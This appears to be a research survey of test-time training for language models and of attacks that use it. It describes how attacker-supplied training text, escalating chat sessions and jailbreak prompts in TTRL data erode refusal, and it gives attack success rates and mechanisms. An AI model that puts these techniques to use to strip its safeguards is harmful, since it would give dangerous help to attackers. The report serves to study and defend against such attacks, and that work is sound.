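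A gradient step raises the scores of the tokens in the text and lowers those of the alternatives. If the step for one token acts directly on the scores, that token's score rises by α(1 − p), where α is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave the token. The score of the fourth token in the example rises by 0.98α and that of the first by only 0.5α, so less probable text changes the model more.

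Entropy minimisation, the rule behind Tent, works badly for language models. When Hu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on geography questions, the model's score fell from 0.245 to 0.078, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. They think the score dropped because entropy minimisation ignores how each token depends on the ones before it.

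### Learning from the request itself

Hu and colleagues' own method, TLM, trains an adapter to lower the perplexity of users' questions, in the hope that this also makes correct answers more likely. A small step with learning rate α changes the log-probability of an answer y to a question x by approximately

α ∇log p(x) · ∇log p(y | x)

The step helps if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, much as Sun and colleagues found for the rotation task. Hu and colleagues tested 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs, and the inner product of the gradients was zero or positive in 98.75% of the batches. This supports the method for ordinary questions, but it doesn't cover questions written to make the update harmful.

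TLM skips questions that the model already predicts well. In the notation of Feng, Qu and colleagues, who built their chat service on TLM, a request with log-perplexity s gets the weight

w = λ·exp(s − τ) if s > τ, and 0 otherwise

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and τ to 3, a τ that corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. A request with s = 2 gets a weight of 0 and causes no update. A request with s = 3.5 gets a weight of 0.1 × e^0.5, or about 0.165, and one with s = 5 gets about 0.74.

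This is the reverse of EATA's rule for images, which skips inputs the model is uncertain about. Hu and colleagues found that unfamiliar questions contributed most to the improvement and that training on very familiar ones could make the model worse. Unfamiliar text therefore has the most influence on a model that uses TLM.

The gains depend on whether the model can see the questions in advance. In the main tests, which were offline, it could train on the whole set of questions. In the online test, which is closer to a live service, it answered questions as they arrived and updated once every 100. The table gives the wording-overlap scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

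| Subject | Frozen baseline | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Every score rose by more than 30% offline, but the scores for medicine and finance rose by only about 5% or 6% online. Some of the improvement may come from imitating the style of the reference answers, but probably not all of it, since offline training also raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with one right answer each.

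Online updating also required less computation as it went on. The model trained on 1,514 of 5,000 questions, because many later questions no longer exceeded the threshold.

TLM keeps its adapter from one question to the next. A service could share that adapter among all its users or start a new one for each session, as Feng, Qu and colleagues did.

### Training on a few worked examples

People often give a language model several solved examples before asking their question. The model normally uses these examples only as input, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, also trained the model on them.

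Their system turns the examples into practice problems. It hides the answer to one example, puts the other examples in the prompt and trains the model to produce the hidden answer, and repeats this for each example. It also shuffles the order of the examples. For visual puzzles, it adds rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, for a total of up to 250 practice problems per puzzle. It trains a new adapter on these problems, answers the real question with the examples still in the prompt, and then discards the adapter.

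The main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to seven examples of a hidden rule, which the model must apply to a new grid. On the 400 public validation puzzles, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18.3% to 47.1%. It reached 53.0% when applied to a stronger model that another group had built.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the weight updates, because the system also answered several transformed versions of each puzzle and took a vote. Akyürek and colleagues had also tuned their settings on 80 of the same puzzles. Combined with a system that solves puzzles by writing programs, the method scored about 62% on the public puzzles but 47.5% on a hidden set. Other approaches can also do well on ARC, as the paper lists a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

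BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, allows a cleaner comparison between reading examples and training on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt and 57.8% after training on the same ten. The effect varied by task, and accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

Sharing one adapter across tasks improved results on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make clear which task is which. But on ARC, the model solved 24% fewer puzzles with a shared adapter than with separate ones. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training on one puzzle interferes with another because the puzzles look too much alike.

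In this design the user supplies answers as well as questions, and so controls what the model learns more directly than in TLM, where the user writes only the question.

### Compressing a long context into weights

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. With full attention, the model uses every earlier token to process each new one, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) restricts attention to roughly the most recent 8,000 tokens and uses weight updates to retain information from the rest.

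After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on the next-token loss for those tokens. The step changes only the MLP layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each updated layer is paired with a frozen MLP layer to preserve what the model learned before these updates. The model also trains on its own output once it has written about 1,000 tokens.

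Dynamic evaluation, the older method from the 2010s, makes similar updates to a model that developers trained in the ordinary way. Tandon and colleagues instead prepare the model for its updates by choosing starting weights W(0) that minimise

L(W(0)) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W(t−1))

This method measures the loss on each token using the weights produced by the updates so far, whereas ordinary training uses W(0) throughout. In a small test on a model without attention, updates barely helped after ordinary training, but after training with this method the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

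With an input of 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters predicted text slightly better than its full-attention counterpart and processed its input 2.7 times as fast. The updates explain only part of the better predictions, because the model already predicted better in the first 1,000 tokens, before it had made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest.

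The weights did not retain arbitrary details. The full-attention model found a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the updating model and 7% for a model with the same short attention window and no updates. Training the updating model before use was also slow, taking 3.4 times as long as training a full-attention model on texts of 8,000 tokens.

Feng, Luo and colleagues avoid training a new model from scratch. Their method, In-Place Test-Time Training, changes one existing matrix W in some of the model's MLP layers after each chunk of text:

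W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Z contains the layer's activations for the tokens in the chunk, and V̂ represents the tokens that follow them. Suppose the token "Ada" produces an activation vector z of length 1, and the next token is "Lovelace", whose vector e also has length 1. With η = 0.5, the update adds 0.5·e·zᵀ to W. If z occurs again, the layer's output gains 0.5·e, which in a one-layer model raises the score of "Lovelace" by 0.5. W now associates the two words, and the system did not have to compute gradients through the whole network.

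The best chunk sizes were 512 and 1,024 tokens. The weights return to their original values at the end of each document. On RULER, a test of long-context skills, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. The model first needed further training on about 35 billion tokens, but the comparison model received the same training, so the extra training does not explain the gains.

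Two later papers modify this method. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the target V̂, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the user's query.

### Agents that learn as they work

A language model working as an agent takes many steps towards a goal, such as searching a room or repairing a program, and reads the result of each step. Long tasks often go wrong because the agent starts repeating actions that have already failed. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by training an adapter during the task and discarding it at the end.

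Every five steps, the system trains on one of three texts: the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest response from its environment, or a summary of the agent's progress. The first option creates a feedback loop because the model learns from text it wrote itself. An agent that is stuck trains on its own repetition and becomes more likely to keep repeating itself. Image classifiers collapse in a similar way when they train on their own wrong labels.

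Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of repeated text. Each token contributes to the loss with weight

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

Here f is the number of times the most frequent three-token sequence containing the token appeared in earlier training text during the same task. A token in a new phrase has a weight of 1, and one in a phrase that has already appeared four times has a weight of 0.2. On failed tasks, ordinary updates moved the model's predictions far from the original ones, to a KL divergence above 2.0, while updates with these token weights kept it below 0.5.

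On ALFWorld, a set of 140 simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time when frozen, 53.1% with ordinary updates on its own reasoning and actions, and 55.7% when those updates gave less weight to repeated text. Training on the environment's responses gave 55.5%, and training on summaries gave 54.3%. On 150 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, the larger Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 57.8% to 62.7%.

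The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 1.9% of the household tasks with its weights frozen and at most 5.5% with updates. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model keep using abilities it already has.

Someone other than the user may write the environment's responses. In ALFWorld the responses come from a simulator, but if an agent browsed the web and trained on what it read, whoever wrote those pages would supply its training data.

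### Models that write their own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model called SEAL to write its own training material. Given a new passage, SEAL lists the passage's implications and trains an adapter on that list. It then has to answer questions about the passage without the text in its context.

SEAL learns to write useful notes by trial and error. During its initial training, it produces several sets of notes for each passage, and a separate copy of the model trains on each set. The developers test each copy on questions with known answers, then train SEAL to write more notes like the ones that helped. Afterwards, it can write notes on passages that have no prepared questions.

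This raised accuracy on questions about the missing passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's notes worked better than notes written by GPT-4.1. On ARC, SEAL instead chose how to transform the examples and which training settings to use. After learning to make these choices, it produced a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20%. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the base model could solve them with suitable test-time training, so the result is weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole.

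*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself, which could in principle include arbitrary code that rewrites the software around the model. In the paper's experiments, as in SEAL, the model can only produce training data and settings.

SEAL's updates are meant to last, so mistakes do more harm than in designs that discard the adapter. Someone who writes a passage can influence the updates only through what the model writes about that passage. Test-time reinforcement learning also uses the model's own output, but it doesn't need known answers because it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

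### Weight updates, memory files and retrieved notes

A language model can appear to learn from its users even when its weights stay fixed and only its input changes. Some systems save notes in a memory file and add them to later prompts. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

Earlier inputs can still do harm when the weights are frozen, because a malicious note can mislead the model each time the system retrieves it. But notes are easier to inspect and correct than weights, since an operator can read a suspicious note and delete it so that later answers no longer draw on it. A weight update is a large set of small numerical changes with no readable meaning, and every later update builds on it. To remove one poisoned update exactly, an operator would have to restore the weights from before it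 and repeat all the harmless updates that followed.

Prompting and training also seem to be good at different things. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a Qwen3.5-9B agent with the same progress summaries, either placed in the prompt or used for training. With the summaries in the prompt, the agent completed 49.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than without summaries. When it trained on them, it completed 54.3%. They suggest that summaries in a prompt compete for space with the growing record of the task. This was one model on one benchmark, but the BIG-Bench Hard results also favour training. The prompt is much better for exact details, as the pass-key test showed.

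Designers can combine prompting with weight updates. Akyürek and colleagues kept the examples in the prompt after training on them. Hu and colleagues describe other methods that retrieve texts related to a request and train on them before answering. With such a method, a poisoned document in the collection could affect the weights as well as the prompt.

### What is in service

All the designs above come from research experiments. Two are from companies with large consumer platforms (In-Place Test-Time Training from ByteDance and the agent method from Kuaishou), but both papers report results from benchmarks, not from a live service.

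In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues wrote that no API (an interface through which other software uses a model) was available specifically for test-time training. Researchers who wanted to try it on a hosted model used general fine-tuning services instead. One of these, Thinking Machines' Tinker, trains an adapter on data the customer sends. The customer chooses the learning rate, adapter size and number of steps. Customers can use such a service to train a model on a request just before the model answers it, but they have to start each update themselves.

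One commercial product, Cursor's Composer, does learn from live use. Its updates have shared scope and arrive as often as every five hours.

Antonelli and colleagues made their observation seven months ago, and it concerns services for developers. A newer service could exist, or a provider could be running updates internally on its customers' conversations. Feng, Qu and colleagues attacked a chat service in November 2026, but they had built it themselves from open models, so it is not evidence of wider use.

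Systems for session-level updates already exist. Wang, Hao and colleagues ran 16 agents at once, each with its own adapter, and could replace an adapter in under a tenth of a second. Completing 140 household tasks took 28.3 minutes with updates and 14.6 minutes without. Training also ran on separate processors, so the updates required more additional computation than the difference in time shows.

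## When a language model trains on text supplied by an attacker

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and test-time training changes the weights that this behaviour depends on. Two 2026 papers measured how well models keep refusing when an attacker supplies the training text. Antonelli and colleagues studied updates that last for a single answer, while Feng and colleagues studied updates that build up over a 12-message session.

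### Why a few gradient steps can weaken refusal

Feng and colleagues explain the risk with a first-order argument, which treats the effect of each small update as a straight line. Let q be the attacker's final request, C the conversation before it, y one possible answer, φ(0) the blank adapter and Δφ(t) the change made by update t. After T − 1 updates, the log-probability of y has changed by approximately

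Σ Δφ(t) · ∇log p(y | C, q; φ(0))

Whether y is a recipe or instructions for a crime, an update makes y more likely if the update points broadly the same way as the gradient of y's probability, and less likely if it points broadly the opposite way.

Suppose an adapter has two weights, the gradient of a harmful answer's log-probability is (3, 1), and an update changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1). The log-probability then rises by approximately 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which multiplies the probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and raises a probability of 10% to about 16%. Eleven such updates would add 5.5 to the log-probability and push the probability above 100%, so the approximation holds only for small total changes.

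In the chat service that Feng and colleagues built, the model trains only on the user's messages, not on answers. They therefore have to explain why training on a question would make a harmful answer more likely. Hu and colleagues had found that the gradients of ordinary questions and their answers mostly point in similar directions, and Feng and colleagues extend this to earlier messages that resemble the final request. But a refusal is also an answer, and their argument does not explain why training would raise the probability of compliance more than that of refusal. One likely reason is that a compliant answer shares more vocabulary and subject matter with the request than a stock refusal does.

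Refusal is also easy to remove because much of it depends on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models with and without safety training and found that their predictions differed most at the start of a harmful answer. Forcing a Llama-2-7B model without safety training to begin with a refusal phrase reduced its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. An update can undo much of the safety training by changing the probabilities of those first words. Fine-tuning the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

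Harmless training text can weaken refusal too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful text still raised the ASR to 52.7%, so similar gradients make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. When they trained an adapter instead, the ASR was 2.4% after 100 ordinary examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

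The damaged model still retained information about which requests were harmful. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing over complying by copying in the final layer's activations from the original model. Training the damaged model on ten refusals brought the attack success rate back to zero.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that training can make a model less safe even when the first steps do not touch the directions in weight space that matter for safety. The curvature of the training loss can bend later steps towards those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the decline in safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The first-order sum can therefore suggest which texts will do the most harm in a few small steps, but it cannot show that a text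 is safe to train on.

### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests. For each request, the model took 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps, gave ten sampled answers and returned to its original weights. The attacker's control over the training text differed between three settings:

- **Request alone.** The model trains on the text of the harmful request and then answers it.
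- **Supplied examples.** The attacker provides five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer.
- **Supplied opening.** The attacker provides the opening words of a compliant answer to the request itself.

The openings only restated the request, so anything harmful in the rest of an answer came from the model's earlier training.

The table gives the average ASR@10 for the seven models with adapters.

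| Gradient steps | Request alone | Supplied examples | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen baseline) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Best number for each model | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

The paper's headline averages of 17%, 95% and 93% come from the last row. Choosing the best number of steps for each model makes little difference in the second and third settings but matters in the first, where no single number of steps gave an average above 12.9%. An attacker who cannot choose the number of steps should expect a smaller effect from the request alone.

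That effect also varied between models. With adapters, training on the request raised ASR@10 from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 22% for Llama3 8B, but did not raise it for Gemma 7B. The two largest models hardly changed, as shown in the next table, which gives each model's best result with an adapter.

| Model | Frozen baseline | Request alone | Supplied examples | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
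| Llama3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |

The test used only 50 requests, so the rise from 4% to 8% for Llama3 70B is a difference of two requests. The larger models also needed more steps. After one step on supplied examples, the ASR@10 was 10% for Llama3 70B and zero for Qwen3 32B. This might not mean that the larger models are more resistant, because Antonelli and colleagues tuned the training settings for the smaller models and adapted them for the larger ones without further tuning.

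A second set of 100 requests, from the JailbreakBench collection, gave similar averages of 23%, 86% and 89%.

### Training compared with reading

Harmful examples in a prompt may make a model more compliant without any training. Antonelli and colleagues therefore put the same five examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The average ASR@10 was 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every request. After five steps of training on the examples, the average was 94.9%. This is strong evidence that the weight updates caused most of the damage in this setting.

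Training on a single example was often enough for the attack to succeed. After five training steps with an adapter, Llama3 8B had an ASR@10 of 98% whether it trained on one example or five. Gemma 7B was less affected. Its ASR@10 was 48% after training on one example and 94% after training on five.

Training on one kind of harm also made models more likely to comply with requests for other kinds. In another test, Antonelli and colleagues updated all the weights of four models on examples from one of five categories, such as cybercrime or violence, and then tested every category. Almost every combination gave an ASR@10 above 85%. Training on openings probably teaches the model to start answers by agreeing, whatever the request.

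Antonelli and colleagues' results only partly support their further conclusion that the updated models became more compliant overall, which they base on fewer refusals of harmless requests. When models trained on supplied examples, Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 12.8% to as low as 0.1%. But Llama3 8B's rose from 30.0% to 57.8% after five steps with an adapter, and some other models also refused more. The judge may have counted some broken answers as refusals.

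### The test on a hosted service

To test whether the attacks work outside a laboratory, Antonelli and colleagues repeated them through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. They used Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. The table gives the ASR@10.

| Model and setting | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, request alone | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, supplied examples | 56% | 2% |
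| Qwen3 8B, supplied opening | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, request alone | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, supplied examples | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, supplied opening | 88% | 98% |

Training on the request alone never worked, and no setting worked with fewer than five steps. With supplied examples, Qwen3 8B's result on the service fell from 56% after five steps to 2% after ten, although the same model reached 100% after ten steps in the local tests. Overtraining is a plausible reason for the drop, because the learning rate on the service was four times the one in the local ten-step runs. The paper's scoring would have counted any broken answers as safe.

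The test shows that a model with 120 billion parameters can stop refusing harmful requests after a few training steps. It is weaker evidence about services that update their models automatically, because Tinker does not do this.

### Answers that only look harmful

Some overtrained models repeated the supplied opening and stopped, while others produced the same few words over and over, or a numbered plan with nothing filled in. When Antonelli and colleagues added their 50 broken outputs to 300 ordinary answers that people had already labelled, the accuracy of their judge, Llama3 70B, fell from 91% to 78%.

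The paper's 13-point figure for inflated ASR comes from this drop. One in seven answers in the enlarged set was broken, so the inflation in a real experiment could be larger or smaller, depending on how often the model breaks down.

Antonelli and colleagues tried two ways of checking whether an answer is coherent. Simple rules for spotting repetition and similar faults caught 45 of the 50 broken outputs, and a language model caught all 50. At first the language model also rejected some genuine answers because the test set had cut them short. After the researchers told it to ignore such cuts, accuracy rose to 92.3%. All their attack results above include a coherence check.

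The check cannot catch fluent but useless answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judging methods with human labels. On one of the two test sets, the JailbreakBench method, whose judging instructions Antonelli and colleagues used, agreed with the human labels least of the six. On the other, which contained no outright refusals, people considered about a third of the answers it marked as successful to be failures. Mu ran the method on a different model, so the error rate may differ for Llama3 70B.

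*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make models less capable. An ASR@10 of 95% therefore does not mean that the instructions the model gives would work.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge a model by the worst of several answers. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the session attack) argue that testing one answer understates the risk because attackers can keep trying. But repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would flag at least one of ten harmless answers about 40% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found that such errors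 accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks based on heavy sampling.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain most of Antonelli and colleagues' results. The frozen models also gave ten answers per request, and their ASR@10 was only 4%, so the judge rarely labelled a plain refusal as harmful. The judge probably makes more errors, though, on the longer, less clear-cut answers that updated models give.

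### Poisoning an adapter over a session

The attacker in Feng and colleagues' experiment has less control, and can only send messages to a chat service and read the replies. The attacker knows that the service adapts during a session but not how, and cannot supply answers for the model to learn from.

Each session has 12 user messages, which escalate from a harmless request to a harmful one. The service replies to each of the first 11 messages and then takes a gradient step on that message. It answers the twelfth using the adapter as updated by those 11 steps, and doesn't train on the twelfth message. Feng and colleagues prepared one sequence for each of 100 harmful behaviours and sent the same messages to a frozen baseline.

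The table gives the results for the final request, with the frozen baseline first. A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Greedy ASR | ASR over all sampled answers | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 50.9% → 68.6% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% → 63% | 47.8% → 62.8% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% → 31% | 14.3% → 27.6% | 20% → 51% |
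| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% → 23% | 14.1% → 22.2% | 19% → 43% |

On average, updating the models added 13.00 percentage points to the greedy attack success rate (ASR) and 22.25 points to ASR@10. It raised every measure for every model. Llama and Gemma were the frozen models that best resisted the conversation, but updating more than doubled their ASR@10.

In the main tests, the model trained on every message, whereas TLM normally skips text that the model already predicts well. Restoring TLM's usual threshold changed the greedy ASR and ASR@10 by at most four points, because the model predicted nearly all the attack messages poorly enough that TLM still trained on them.

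Feng and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 200 answers. It matched the human labels on 96% of them, missed no harmful answers and wrongly flagged eight harmless ones. They had chosen it from 13 candidates partly for its agreement on the same 200 answers, so its accuracy on new ones may be slightly lower. The same judge scored both versions of each model, so much of any general bias should cancel out when the versions are compared.

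The model's own refusals were the service's only protection. In a separate test, a guard model that screened the messages flagged every sequence before the final request.

### What happens when the training text changes

If the first-order argument is right, updates should help the attacker most when the model trains on text that resembles the final request. Feng and colleagues tested this by keeping the conversation the same but secretly training the model on other text after each reply. Each cell gives the greedy attack success rate (ASR), then ASR@10.

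| Training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen baseline) | 59%, 67% | 50%, 69% | 15%, 20% | 13%, 19% |
| The attacker's messages | 72%, 85% | 63%, 85% | 31%, 51% | 23%, 43% |
| Harmless, same topic | 55%, 64% | 49%, 66% | 23%, 30% | 8%, 14% |
| Harmful, different topic | 64%, 72% | 51%, 74% | 17%, 26% | 6%, 21% |
| Harmless, different topic | 52%, 67% | 42%, 58% | 14%, 21% | 19%, 28% |

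The average ASR@10 was 44% for the frozen models and 66% when the same models trained on the attacker's messages. It was 44% when they trained on either kind of harmless text, and 48% when they trained on harmful text about another topic. Most of the increase therefore depended on text that was both harmful and on the topic of the final request. Updating alone did not raise the average, at least over 11 small steps with an adapter.

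The damage was similarly narrow. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the final request without the earlier conversation. With greedy decoding, the attack success rate was 1% with a blank adapter, 8% with the adapter from that request's own session, and 2.1% with adapters from other sessions. Antonelli and colleagues did see damage spread across categories, probably because their attacker could supply openings as well as requests.

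Another control, sending the final request itself at every turn, fits the first-order argument less well. It changed ASR@10 by at most two points on three of the four models, although the argument predicts that it should be very effective, since no other text resembles the request as closely. On Llama-3.1-8B it raised ASR@10 from 4% to 26%, which is close to what Antonelli and colleagues found when they trained Llama3 8B on the request alone. One possible explanation for the weak effect on the other models is that a model predicts repeated text better each time, so the loss shrinks and later updates become weaker. The conversation also fills up with refusals, which makes another refusal more likely.

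The effect of updating did not depend entirely on the order of the messages. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the first 11 messages, both versions of each model gave fewer harmful answers, but updating still added 16 to 26 points to ASR@10.

### Changed weights and changed replies

Updates can affect the final answer through the weights that produce it and through the model's earlier replies. Feng and colleagues separated these effects by pairing conversations from some Qwen3-8B sessions with adapters from others, using TLM's usual threshold. Each cell gives the greedy ASR, then ASR@10.

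| Conversation | Blank adapter | Adapter from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen model | 59%, 67% | 66%, 71% |
| From the updating model | 60%, 80% | 73%, 85% |
| None | 1%, 5% | 8%, 35% |

The adapter weakened refusal in every row. The clearest case is the last row, where ASR@10 rose from 5% to 35% even though no conversation could have persuaded the model.

With a conversation present, however, the replies accounted for more of the rise in ASR@10 than the adapter did. The updating model's replies raised ASR@10 from 67% to 80% even with a blank adapter, while the attack's adapter raised it only to 71% with the frozen model's replies. Some of these differences amount to only four or five requests out of 100. Updating caused both effects, since the messages were identical. As a defence, deleting the adapter just before the final answer but keeping the conversation would leave most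 of the rise in ASR@10.

### Attacks that gained nothing from updating

Feng and colleagues also tried two existing styles of multi-turn jailbreak that avoid openly harmful requests until the end. Each used five messages, so the model made four updates instead of eleven.

Updating did not consistently help either attack style. With the first, which relies on analogies, ASR@10 changed by anywhere from −16 to +4 points, and greedy ASR fell on three of the four models. With the second, which approaches its target through seemingly harmless questions, no measure changed by more than 2.5 points. This fits the finding that updates need harmful text on the right topic to help an attack, although the smaller number of updates may also have contributed.

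The analogy-based style was still a strong attack on some frozen models. Its ASR@10 was 64% on frozen Gemma-4-E4B and 49% on frozen Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 43% and 51% for the escalating messages with updates on. An attacker who can choose between these styles would therefore gain little or nothing from updates on those two models. On the two Qwen models, the escalating messages reached 85% with updates on, compared with 67% and 69% for the best of the three styles against the frozen versions.

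## When a language model trains on its own majority answer

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an attacker supplies only the question. The model generates several answers and trains on the majority answer, so what an attacker can train it to do depends largely on the answers it already tends to produce.

### Voting, rewarding and updating

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, designed the method for questions with short final answers, such as maths problems. For each question x, the system works as follows:

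1. It samples 64 answers from the model.
2. It extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label ŷ.
3. It gives each sampled answer a reward r of 1 if its final answer equals ŷ, and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers to raise the expected reward.

The update is

θ ← θ + η∇E[r(y)], where ∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y)∇log p(y | x; θ)]

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the model's possible answers. In practice, the training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question:

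A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

Answers with a positive A become more probable and those with a negative A less probable. The model becomes more confident in its current majority answer, much as an image classifier becomes more confident in its current prediction under entropy minimisation.

This worked well on maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The models trained on the test questions themselves, without answers, making 10 to 80 passes over the maths sets. A live service that received each question once would probably gain less, and Zuo and colleagues leave continuously arriving data to future work.

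Training can help even when the majority answer is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so varied that, when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed what repeated voting does to the model's preferences. If the winning answer has probability p, training to convergence on one round of rewards would change it to

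p′ = p·e^(1/β)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. A single gradient step goes only part of the way. If the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct.

If a model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers doesn't correct it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on the vote's error rate for questions with two possible answers. With 65 samples, the vote is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time, but at least 99.4% of the time if the model is right 30% of the time.

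Higher average scores can also hide losses on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three small models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and found that only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Most of the overall gain came from more consistent answers to problems the models could already solve.

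### How a minority of refusals can win the vote

A jailbreak prompt has no short final answer, but the system still extracts one, usually the last token. Suppose a model answers such a prompt 64 times. It refuses 24 times, always with the same ending, and gives 40 harmful answers, no more than five of which share an ending. The refusals' ending wins the vote with 24, although the model complied in most of its answers.

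Each refusal then gets a reward of 1 and each harmful answer gets 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so A is 1.29 for refusals and −0.77 for harmful answers. With β set to 1, the formula from He and colleagues gives an upper limit on the share of refusals after each round. This limit rises from 37.5% to 62%, then 82%, then 92%.

The result reverses if the harmful answers share an ending. If 30 of the 40 ended in the same number, that number would win the vote 30 to 24, and the model would learn to comply.

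Refusals tend to be more uniform than harmful answers. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (*Safety Instincts*, 2025) measured the average entropy per token in answers to jailbreak prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.48 in safe answers and 1.16 in harmful ones, and the other three models they tested showed the same pattern.

### Jailbreak prompts among maths questions

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds jailbreak prompts to the questions a model trains on. The attacker does not control the answers, the vote or the reward. The model trained on AMC, a set of 83 competition maths problems, plus about 50 jailbreak prompts (60% as many).

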